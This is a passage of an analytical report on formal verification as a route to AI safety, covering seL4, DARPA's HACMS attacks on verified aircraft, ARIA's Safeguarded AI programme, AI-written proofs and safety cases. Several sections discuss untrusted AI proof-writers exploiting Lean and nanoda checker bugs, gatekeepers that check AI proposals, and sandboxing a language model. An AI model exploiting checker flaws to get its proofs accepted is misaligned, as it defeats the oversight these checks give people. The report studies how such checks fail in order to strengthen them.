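Dalrymple and colleagues hope for specifications that are "auditable-to-all-parties" and certificates that people can check even if they barely trust one another. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify because each could verify what the others were doing. The critic replied that a buyer who checks a synthesiser's proof line by line still doesn't know whether the synthesiser on the bench matches it. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. To find out, the buyer would need the full design and might have to take the machine apart, and giving many people that access would create security risks. A chatbot's user can't even see the machine and has no direct way to tell whether the company is running the system it proved things about.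 Nuclear treaties have the same problem, and countries deal with it by sending inspectors.

The mismatch can arise within the software itself. SecureDNA is a system that lets DNA synthesis companies compare orders with a database of hazards while keeping both secret. Cryptographers had published rigorous proofs about its underlying mathematics. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined the protocols the system actually used. They had to work these out partly from the source code because the written descriptions were too incomplete.

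Sherman and colleagues found that a step in SecureDNA meant to let both sides confirm each other's identity worked in only one direction. The database could not confirm who was contacting it, which weakened the limits on how many queries anyone could send. This weakness did not depend on breaking the cryptography, and the published proofs were still correct. Those proofs also didn't address whether a company gets a valid answer about its order, which is the purpose of screening. SecureDNA's developers told the researchers that they also rely on monitoring to catch misuse, and the developers fixed the identity check in a later version.

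The case also supports the critic's opponents, because Sherman and colleagues first noticed the flaw through formal analysis. They modelled the protocol as the code implemented it, and used a tool to search for every essentially different way it could run. They then verified the repair with the same tool. They note that such an analysis still wouldn't detect ordinary programming errors, because it examines a model of the protocol and not the code.

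For hardware, Omohundro proposes recording each component's history from the factory onwards, with cryptographic signatures that anyone can check. A chip could also hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement of which program it is running, so that a remote user could confirm it. Users would still have to trust the factory, because a dishonest one could put a genuine key into an altered chip. But inspectors could watch a few factories closely instead of opening every machine.

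Sampling would not be enough against a deliberate attack. If inspectors dismantled 300 out of 10,000 synthesisers and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% had been altered. That is useful for finding manufacturing defects, but if an attacker had altered a single machine, the inspectors would have only a 3% chance of picking it.

Even if a proof matched its machine perfectly, it would protect people only from that machine. On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a policy that, for the first time, requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers, which must screen orders and verify their customers' identities. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the policy covers newly made synthesisers but not the many already in use, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back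 old machines. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable for federally funded science but says Congress would have to pass a law to cover everyone else.

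## Which demonstrations exist and which are missing

Advocates of safety proofs could answer many of these objections with one good example. To convince a sceptic, it would need four features:

1. The system is capable and general, like a large language model.
2. The proved property is something people care about, such as not injuring anyone.
3. The setting is realistic, with physical hardware and people who try to make the system fail.
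4. Outsiders can check the proof, including its specification and assumptions, without trusting the developers.

No demonstration so far has all four features. Proofs about trained networks and shielded controllers cover small systems that do a single job, mostly in simulation. The demonstrations that do best on the other three features are ordinary programs with no learned parts.

### The seL4 kernel

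The best-known example is still seL4, an operating system kernel. By 2009 its developers at the research group Trustworthy Systems had verified its 7,500 lines of C with a 200,000-line proof. The proof rules out buffer overflows, for example, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and may overwrite other data.

According to slides by Heiser (2009), one of the developers, testing found 16 bugs and verification found about 460, of which 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Attempting a proof can expose a mistake in the specification if the code does something different, but not if the code contains the same mistake.

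The project took about 25 person-years, of which 12 went into verifying the kernel and 10 into building the tools. Heiser puts the cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a conventional security certification at one of the strictest levels. (The two don't cover the same things, so this doesn't show that proof is cheaper in general.)

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes later proofs that are closer to what users want. One shows that a program can't change data without permission, and another shows that it can't learn other programs' secrets. By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The seL4 project has since completed both security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. The proof about secrets doesn't cover timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long another program takes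 to run.

Random testing of CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine instructions, gives some evidence that such proofs hold up in practice. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that by 2011 a tool that generates random programs had found 325 bugs in various C compilers. The few bugs it found in CompCert were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found no wrong translations by the verified part.

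### Attacks on verified aircraft

The US defence research agency DARPA went further in its HACMS programme and had professional attackers try to break into vehicles running verified software. The aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The attackers had the source code and all the design documents, and typically had six weeks per round. The table combines the account by Fisher and colleagues with the one by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018).

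| Software | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Attack either aircraft | They hijacked the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter within an hour |
| Phase 1 | Attack the quadcopter by radio | They failed to break in |
| Phase 2 | Also run any code, with full privileges, in the part of the onboard computer that handled the camera | They destroyed the camera software but could not affect the flight |
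| Phase 3 | Plant malware through the helicopter's USB port or in its camera software | The helicopter's defences stopped both attacks |

In the first phase, the engineers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code and proved that the code was free of memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. In the second phase, they used seL4 to separate the critical software on the onboard computer from an unverified camera program. In the third phase, they added a geofence, a shield that keeps the aircraft inside its permitted area.

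The attackers' final report found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components. It described the aircraft as resilient against "most forms of attack". Several other forms were outside the proofs:

- Anyone who stole an authorised user's identity could give the aircraft any order, including one to crash.
- An attacker could jam the radio link.
- The engineers assumed that the hardware worked correctly.
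- The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because seL4 ran on the computer between it and the outside world.
- Most of the tool that assembled the final software was unverified.

HACMS is strong evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in security came from proof. The engineers also encrypted the quadcopter's communications, which had been open to anyone, and rewrote its software in a safer programming language. The attackers' failure to break in is also a test result, and a more skilled team might have succeeded.

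The camera program is the part most relevant to AI. Nobody had proved anything about it, and the attackers could make it do anything, yet the aircraft kept flying. The same arrangement could isolate a learned system, but it wouldn't make the system's output safe to act on. The aircraft's navigation would be at risk if it relied on the camera.

### Proof becomes cheap

Until recently, few organisations could afford such proofs. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) still described proof work on seL4 as largely human-driven. That July, Kan, Kan and Ertel reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) that a general coding agent had proved every statement they gave it, including all 318 in a collection where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

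The clearest comparison with seL4 is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code in 102 days, using AI agents to write the proofs. If both researchers worked full time, that is little more than half a person-year, compared with 12 person-years for the original seL4 kernel proof. They could use tools that did not exist in 2009, and they didn't prove that one program can't obtain another's secret data. But their proof covers start-up code, assembly code and devices that write directly to memory, all of which seL4's proofs leave as assumptions.

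They also verified several small programs that run on xv6. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem doesn't require any output, so a system that never responded would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. Their work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor, which the proof assumes is correct.

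The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The proof checker Rocq checks it, so people need to read the theorem but not the proof. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, and much of their own work was designing the specifications and intermediate steps.

Other projects report similar savings. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directed a few AI agents for five weeks and produced verified software and a processor design, which he sent for manufacture. He argues that verification used to add work but now saves it, because one person can direct many agents without reviewing their proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that the cost of assurance for its security software fell by a factor of 20 to 40. It also describes errors that the proofs missed, such as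 an encoder that was correct for only one choice of parameters.

The table compares these results with the four features.

| Demonstration | Capable, general system | Property people care about | Realistic setting | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that advise pilots | No | Partly: sensible advice, not a safe flight | No: the network alone | Partly: they must trust a large verifier |
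| Learned controllers with certificates or shields | No | Yes: avoiding collisions, for example | Mostly simulated | Often |
| seL4 | No | Yes: programs can't interfere with each other | Yes | Yes |
| HACMS aircraft | No | Yes: attackers can't take control | Yes | Partly: the helicopter's code is restricted |
| xv6 | No | Partly: correct output from a few commands | Partly: a teaching system | Yes |

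The agents that wrote the xv6 proof run on a capable, general AI system, but nobody proved anything about the agents.

### The British programme that changed course

Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads ARIA. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed for a demonstration with nearly all these features. Ammann explains that the early 2024 plan was for frontier AI to do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's intended applications included energy networks and clinical trials. It hoped that success would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks the AI's proposals before anyone acts on them.

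ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, and it paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. Shortly before applications closed in late 2025, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. He recalls in his interview with ARIA that the agency's chief technology officer then suggested stopping the process immediately. ARIA did so and moved the £18 million to the programme's tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

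ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications. According to Ammann's programme page, those projects were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a service much safer than a general chatbot. The plan relied on the assumption that companies might hold back the most dangerous AI in the meantime, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she made cybersecurity the first application.

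Ammann gives two reasons for the overall change. One is the fast progress of general-purpose AI, which had already led Dalrymple to drop the specialised models and also made defending against attacks more urgent. The other is that an international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely to be reached in time, so ARIA decided to make society more resilient instead. Neither reason is that the original demonstration proved impossible. ARIA stopped before the main attempt, so the programme provides little evidence about whether it was feasible.

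The new plan resembles HACMS. Teams will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the software. By November 2026, Ammann's programme had not announced the winners of a funding call that closed on 1 July, so there were no attack results to judge.

The earlier funding has mostly produced groundwork. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. This could be useful preparation, but it doesn't yet guarantee anything about an AI system. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend its methods to physical systems as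 the tools improve.

### A bet about a lock

In August 2024, advocates of provable safety published a list of suggested projects that included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, offered to bet that nobody would try to build the lock or that the attempt would fail. One of the advocates accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

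Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and manufactured at least three locks that match it by the end of 2026. The design has to allow at least a thousand different keys and be public before anyone tries to pick the locks. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The advocate wins if the experts make credible attempts and all fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

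At these odds, the advocate needed only about a 9% chance of winning to break even, so accepting the bet didn't mean he was confident of winning. He later put his chance below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, since he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. The deadline for making the locks is the end of this month.

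A lock is a good test of whether anyone can model a physical object well enough to defeat a clever opponent, because it has few parts and a much simpler specification than "do no harm". Even so, "pick" is difficult to define precisely. If Hatfield-Dodds wins his bet because nobody tried to build an unpickable lock, the result won't show whether one is possible. Another advocate declined to bet, explaining that he was saying the projects should happen, not that they would.

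### Why the full demonstration is missing

Verified software is scarce in large part because proofs were expensive until 2026. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. They add that software companies rarely have to pay for the damage their bugs cause, so they have little reason to hire such experts. If cost was the main obstacle, verified kernels, compilers and security software should now become much more common.

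Cost is a less convincing explanation for the lack of proofs about general AI systems. When AI learned to prove hard theorems, mathematicians already had long lists of precisely stated conjectures for it to try. Safety researchers have no comparable list of formal statements whose proof would show that a language model is safe. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

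Advocates can also reasonably say that hardly anyone has tried. ARIA cancelled the most relevant parts of its programme early, and nobody had started on the lock when its backer lowered his forecast. With more money, researchers would probably produce good demonstrations of narrow properties, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably refuses unsigned orders, but money might not be enough for broader ones. A participant in the discussion of the lock, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, recalled that researchers in that field took decades to define much simpler concepts and still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong or to use the wrong definition of security.

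The critics' explanation, that the task is infeasible, is strongest for these broad properties, such as never helping anyone to cause serious harm. Making proofs easier to produce has not yet led to a specification of harm or a trustworthy model of the human body. The explanation is much weaker for containment. HACMS showed that engineers can isolate a component they don't trust, even when an attacker controls it completely. Under the xv6 theorem, a user can run an unverified program in a restricted mode without corrupting the kernel. Replacing that program with a language model would not require a new theory of harm, but the proof would limit only what the model could do to the computer, not what it could persuade a person to do.

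## What evidence would raise confidence in a safety proof

A regulator who receives a valid safety proof still has to decide how much risk remains. Suppose a proof about a DNA synthesiser limits the chance that it ever causes serious harm to b. That limit holds only if the specification covers every serious harm, the world model is right, and the checker, code and hardware work as the proof assumes. If harm occurs, either one of these conditions failed or the synthesiser was unlucky within the proved limit. Therefore

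chance of harm ≤ b + s + m + c,

where s is the chance that the specification omits the harm, m is the chance that the world model is wrong, and c is the chance that the checker, code or hardware is faulty. The inequality holds even if these failures tend to occur together.

If the proven bound b is one in a billion and the doubt about the model m is 1%, the total is about 1%, even with s and c at zero. Proving a bound of one in a trillion instead would lower the total by less than a millionth of a percentage point, while halving m would lower it to about 0.5%.

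The 1% describes how unsure people are about a single model, so it doesn't grow with the number of orders the synthesiser fills, unlike the per-step error rate in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, which compounds. It is also the most that a flaw in the model can contribute to the total. If a flaw would cause harm only one time in ten, the contribution is 0.1%, but somebody then has to justify the "one in ten".

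### Where verified software has failed

Software that already has proofs is a starting point for estimating these doubts. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers must keep their copies of the same data consistent. The researchers read and tested the code for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, which were the main subject of the proofs.

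Eleven of the bugs were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, a Verdi server crashed if a request arrived in pieces, because its programmers had assumed that requests always arrive whole. Chapar could receive the same message twice and overwrite new data with old.

IronFleet had no bugs in its connecting code, but its verification tools had three. The theorem prover it came with couldn't start because the package included libraries for the wrong type of processor. The tool that ran the prover stopped reading the output before the crash message, then reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false.

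Random testing of CompCert, the verified C compiler, had shown a similar pattern in 2011. Six bugs that produced wrong code were in an unverified early stage of the compiler. Two more came from the mathematical model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, but another program caught these before they did any damage. The testers found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tried, but none in CompCert's, which are verified.

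AI-written software with proofs is too new to have a long track record. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing an AI-written, verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs. According to the passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million runs found two bugs in total, both outside what the proofs covered, and no memory errors in the application code.

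The most disputed case concerns two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that verification missed, nine of them in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The developer, Cryspen, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputes this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

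| Verified software | Bugs found | Location |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 16 | 11 in connecting code, 3 in verification tools, 2 in specifications |
| CompCert | 8, plus a few crashes | 6 in an unverified stage, 2 in the processor model |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | 9 in unverified code, the rest disputed |
| zlib in Lean | 2 | Both outside the proofs |

These counts suggest that proved code is very reliable but that its surroundings often are not. Each of the three systems Fonseca and colleagues studied had at least one serious defect, so a developer who puts c at 0.1% should be able to explain why the new system is different.

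The bug counts are weaker evidence that proof is the best use of an engineer's time. Fonseca and colleagues contrast the absence of protocol bugs in the verified prototypes with bug reports from four unverified systems, but only 12 of the 555 reports they sampled concerned protocols. Many of the rest were about features that the prototypes lacked. In a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that proof should be compared with other methods given the same resources, and these studies don't include that comparison.

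### Checkers that fail in different ways

A second proof checker adds a lot of assurance if its errors are independent of the first one's. Events in the summer of 2026 showed how far people can rely on that independence.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a repair to its kernel, the small core that checks every proof, after Patrick Hulin found a bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the "disproof" exploited another kernel bug. The developers fixed that bug within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July.

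An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug. But Kumar showed that a single false proof could get past both checkers by exploiting the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, according to Lean's release notes. The August release fixed several more kernel bugs. According to Lean, one of these, like Kumar's, affected even people who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, unless they also used an external checker.

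These bugs are a small worry for an honest mathematician, because only a very peculiar proof would exploit them. They matter more when an untrusted AI writes the proof and benefits if it is accepted. A good defence would be to store the proof and recheck it later with a program written after the proof was finished, since an attacker can't easily target a checker that doesn't exist yet. Lean also has a public test bench for independent checkers, which includes false proofs that they must reject.

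Users also have to check what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that seem to prove the theorem. They exploit a function that cuts text into pieces. For one extreme input, Lean's mathematical definition of the function gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the whole text. Any statement follows from that contradiction. The proof used an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

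Larger verification tools need the same scrutiny. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how random testing led to fixes for fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in the program that generated the tests. Random testing also found soundness bugs in commercial tools that chip companies rely on before approving a design.

### Specifications that catch deliberate faults

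IronFleet's specification had a gap that no checker could have detected. The servers are supposed to carry out each request once, even if the network delivers it twice, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the servers no longer discarded duplicates, and the proof still passed. With those seven lines changed, a bank running on IronFleet could subtract one withdrawal twice. (The developers said they had known about the omission and had a different understanding of what the specification promised.)

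A direct way to test a specification is to break the system on purpose and check whether the proof then fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of code at random. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to find a harmful change that still passed verification in one function, and 8,015 in another. They also looked for absurd consequences of the specification by combining it with a simple counter program, and proved that a single "add one" request could leave the counter at any value.

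*Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) tested theorems that a language model had written about business software against 11 planted bugs. Counterexamples exposed eight of the bugs. The theorems affected by the other three were among those the system could neither prove nor refute. That is tolerable if developers treat a missing proof as a failure, but dangerous if they assume the prover only needed more time.

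Planted faults also help to interpret a verification project that finds nothing. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, and credits the library's existing tests. That explanation is plausible, but a project with specifications too weak to detect such vulnerabilities would have reported the same result. A specification that has already caught real mistakes is easier to trust. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler built with Claude Code. One proof kept failing because the compiler generated no code for certain copies of a number from memory to a register.

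If a specification catches all of 300 planted faults, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of fault. Fonseca and colleagues advise that people who didn't write the specification should write its tests. For a DNA synthesiser, biologists from outside the company could secretly prepare dangerous sequences and check whether the specification permits any of them. This would shrink s, but slowly, because the biologists can test only for dangers they can think of.

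### World models that predict in advance

People can nearly always adjust a world model to fit old data, so a prediction made before the observation is better evidence. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) gives a small example from payment software. The payment service sometimes approves only part of the amount requested. A formal model predicted that the software would then treat the order as fully paid. When the researchers ran the unmodified software, it recorded a $16.80 charge for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid.

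The prediction was specific and could easily have been wrong, so its success is good evidence for the model of the software. It is weaker evidence about the payment service, because the researchers ran the software against an imitation of the service.

For the braking car, engineers could publish the predicted stopping distance for new combinations of speed, tyres and weather, and then measure it. The most informative tests would be near the limits that the proof relies on. A hundred correct predictions on dry roads are weak evidence about the wet road on which the car needs all of its 90 metres. Tests near the limits matter even more if a capable learned system searches for actions that score well under the model, since it may choose actions for which the model is wrong.

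Ammann proposes to keep testing the model during use by checking whether incoming observations are consistent with it. If the proof assumes braking of at least 2.5 m/s² and the car records 2.2, the engineers learn that a premise is false, perhaps before anyone is hurt. A long record without such warnings reduces m, but only for the conditions in the record. Engineers can't test some world models this way, such as a model of what a new pathogen does to people.

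### Attacks on the finished system

Attacks on the HACMS aircraft added to what the proof had shown, because the attackers didn't have to accept the engineers' division between proved and unproved parts and also tested the connections between them. Fonseca and colleagues' testing tools, which concentrate on such connections, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of safety if people know how good the attackers are. To measure this, developers could plant flaws without telling the attackers and count how many the attackers find. Suppose the developers think there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw in the code, and the attackers find 90% of the planted ones. If the attackers find no real flaw, the chance that one exists falls to about 0.5%. This assumes that real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones, which is optimistic when the developers are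 unaware of the real ones.

Attackers also improve. The 2026 bugs in Lean were found partly because AI made the search easier, so a system that survived six weeks of human attack in 2015 has not been tested against the attacks it would face now. An old result should count for less each year unless somebody attacks the system again.

### Joining proof and statistics in a safety case

Developers need a way to combine such different evidence in one argument. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators use a *safety case*, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a hierarchy of claims. Each claim is supported by narrower claims or by direct evidence, and the writers of the case must explain why the evidence is sufficient.

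For the shielded car, the top claim might be that it fails to stop for a stationary pedestrian in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. A theorem shows that it stops if the detector reports the pedestrian in time and the brakes deliver at least 2.5 m/s². Tests on random scenes put an upper bound on how often the detector misses, and measurements support the braking figure. Attempted attacks and independent checkers support the claim that the car runs the proved code. The theorem removes the need to test every command the neural network might issue, but the top claim can't be stronger than the evidence about the detector.

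Bloomfield and Rushby also explain how confidence from design evidence can reduce the testing needed. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it survives another n hours is about 50%. If engineers have also examined the design and are 95% sure that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure.

Most of this confidence comes from before the test, though the test adds some. A system without faults never fails, so before any testing, the system being tested has at least a 95% chance of running for any length of time. After n hours without a failure, its chance of running for another n hours is nearly 99%, and for another 10n hours about 96%, even assuming the least favourable failure rate for a faulty system.

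Bloomfield and Rushby extend the method to a whole fleet by *bootstrapping*. Aircraft of one type may fly a billion hours in total, but far fewer in their first year. If the first year involves 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and a first year without failures then supports the next. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, rejects bootstrapping based on tests and experience alone. He accepts it where engineers have justified confidence beforehand, but early users still bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable. Their reply works for machines whose faults show up in minor incidents first, but not for an AI system whose first failure could be irreversible.

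### Whether the numbers mean anything

The 95% is a person's judgment rather than a measured frequency, and two careful engineers could read the same safety case and give different figures. In commercial aviation, decades of very low accident rates suggest that these judgments are sound, but AI systems with safety proofs have no such record.

Bensalem and colleagues think this kind of confidence doesn't transfer to learned components, because engineers can reasonably hope that a small conventional program is perfect, but not that a neural network is. A 95% chance of having no faults could therefore be a reasonable estimate for a shield, but hardly for the network it monitors.

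In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) wants researchers to stop using "language of certainty" such as "guarantee" and "ensure" about the safety of general AI. He argues partly by applying Rice's theorem to AI agents, though he acknowledges that this leaves room for a proof about a particular agent. His stronger point is that an agent can follow every rule and still cause harm, because nobody can fully predict what its actions will do in the physical world.

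Stating a 1% doubt about the world model answers some of Jilk's complaint, since the phrase "guaranteed safe" omits that doubt completely. But an invented 1% could mislead people just as badly. The best test of such estimates would be the assessors' track record. If they say they are 95% sure about each of 100 verified systems, outsiders should later find serious faults in about five. Such records were impractical when a proof took years, but AI can now produce verified software quickly enough to supply hundreds of cases. Those cases would show whether assessors estimate c well, but not whether they estimate m well in biology, where there are far fewer results to score.

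Even poor estimates can show which part of a safety case needs work. If experts disagree about whether the chance that a world model is wrong is 0.1% or 10%, they still agree that it is far larger than a proved bound of one in a billion, so neither group has a reason to spend more money on tightening the bound.

### Findings that should lower confidence

Failing a test should usually change developers' confidence more than passing one. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that their world model has a serious flaw. They devise a test that a flawed model would fail half the time and a sound one only 1% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of a flaw to about 0.5%, while a failure raises it to about 34%. After a failure, it would take six independent passes to bring that chance back below 1%.

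Several other findings should have a similar effect:

- The proof still passes after someone has made the system dangerous on purpose.
- Attackers succeed by a route that the proof was supposed to exclude. (If they steal a password and the proof never covered stolen passwords, the specification is the problem.)
- An independent checker rejects the proof, or the proof depends on an axiom that nobody approved.
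- The developers weakened the specification after the original proof failed, without giving a reason that outsiders accept.
- The system that people use differs from the one in the proof.

Developers who prove things about a translation of their code can miss differences between the translation and the original. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi examines hax, a tool that translates Rust programs in 35 phases into a language for proofs. He identifies three types of gap between the original code and the translation, including distortions of details relevant to security.

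A bug report can lead to work that makes a system more trustworthy. After testing found bugs in CompCert, its main developer extended the proof to cover some of the code where they had occurred, which removed a source of doubt. Years of use can also show how often faults appear. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that HACL*, an older verified library with 135,000 lines of generated code, had several bugs in nine years.

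A lack of reported faults is much weaker evidence if outsiders can't look for faults or have been discouraged from reporting them. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. Whichever company was right, a regulator who sees no new bug reports after such a dispute can't tell whether the software has improved or people have stopped looking.
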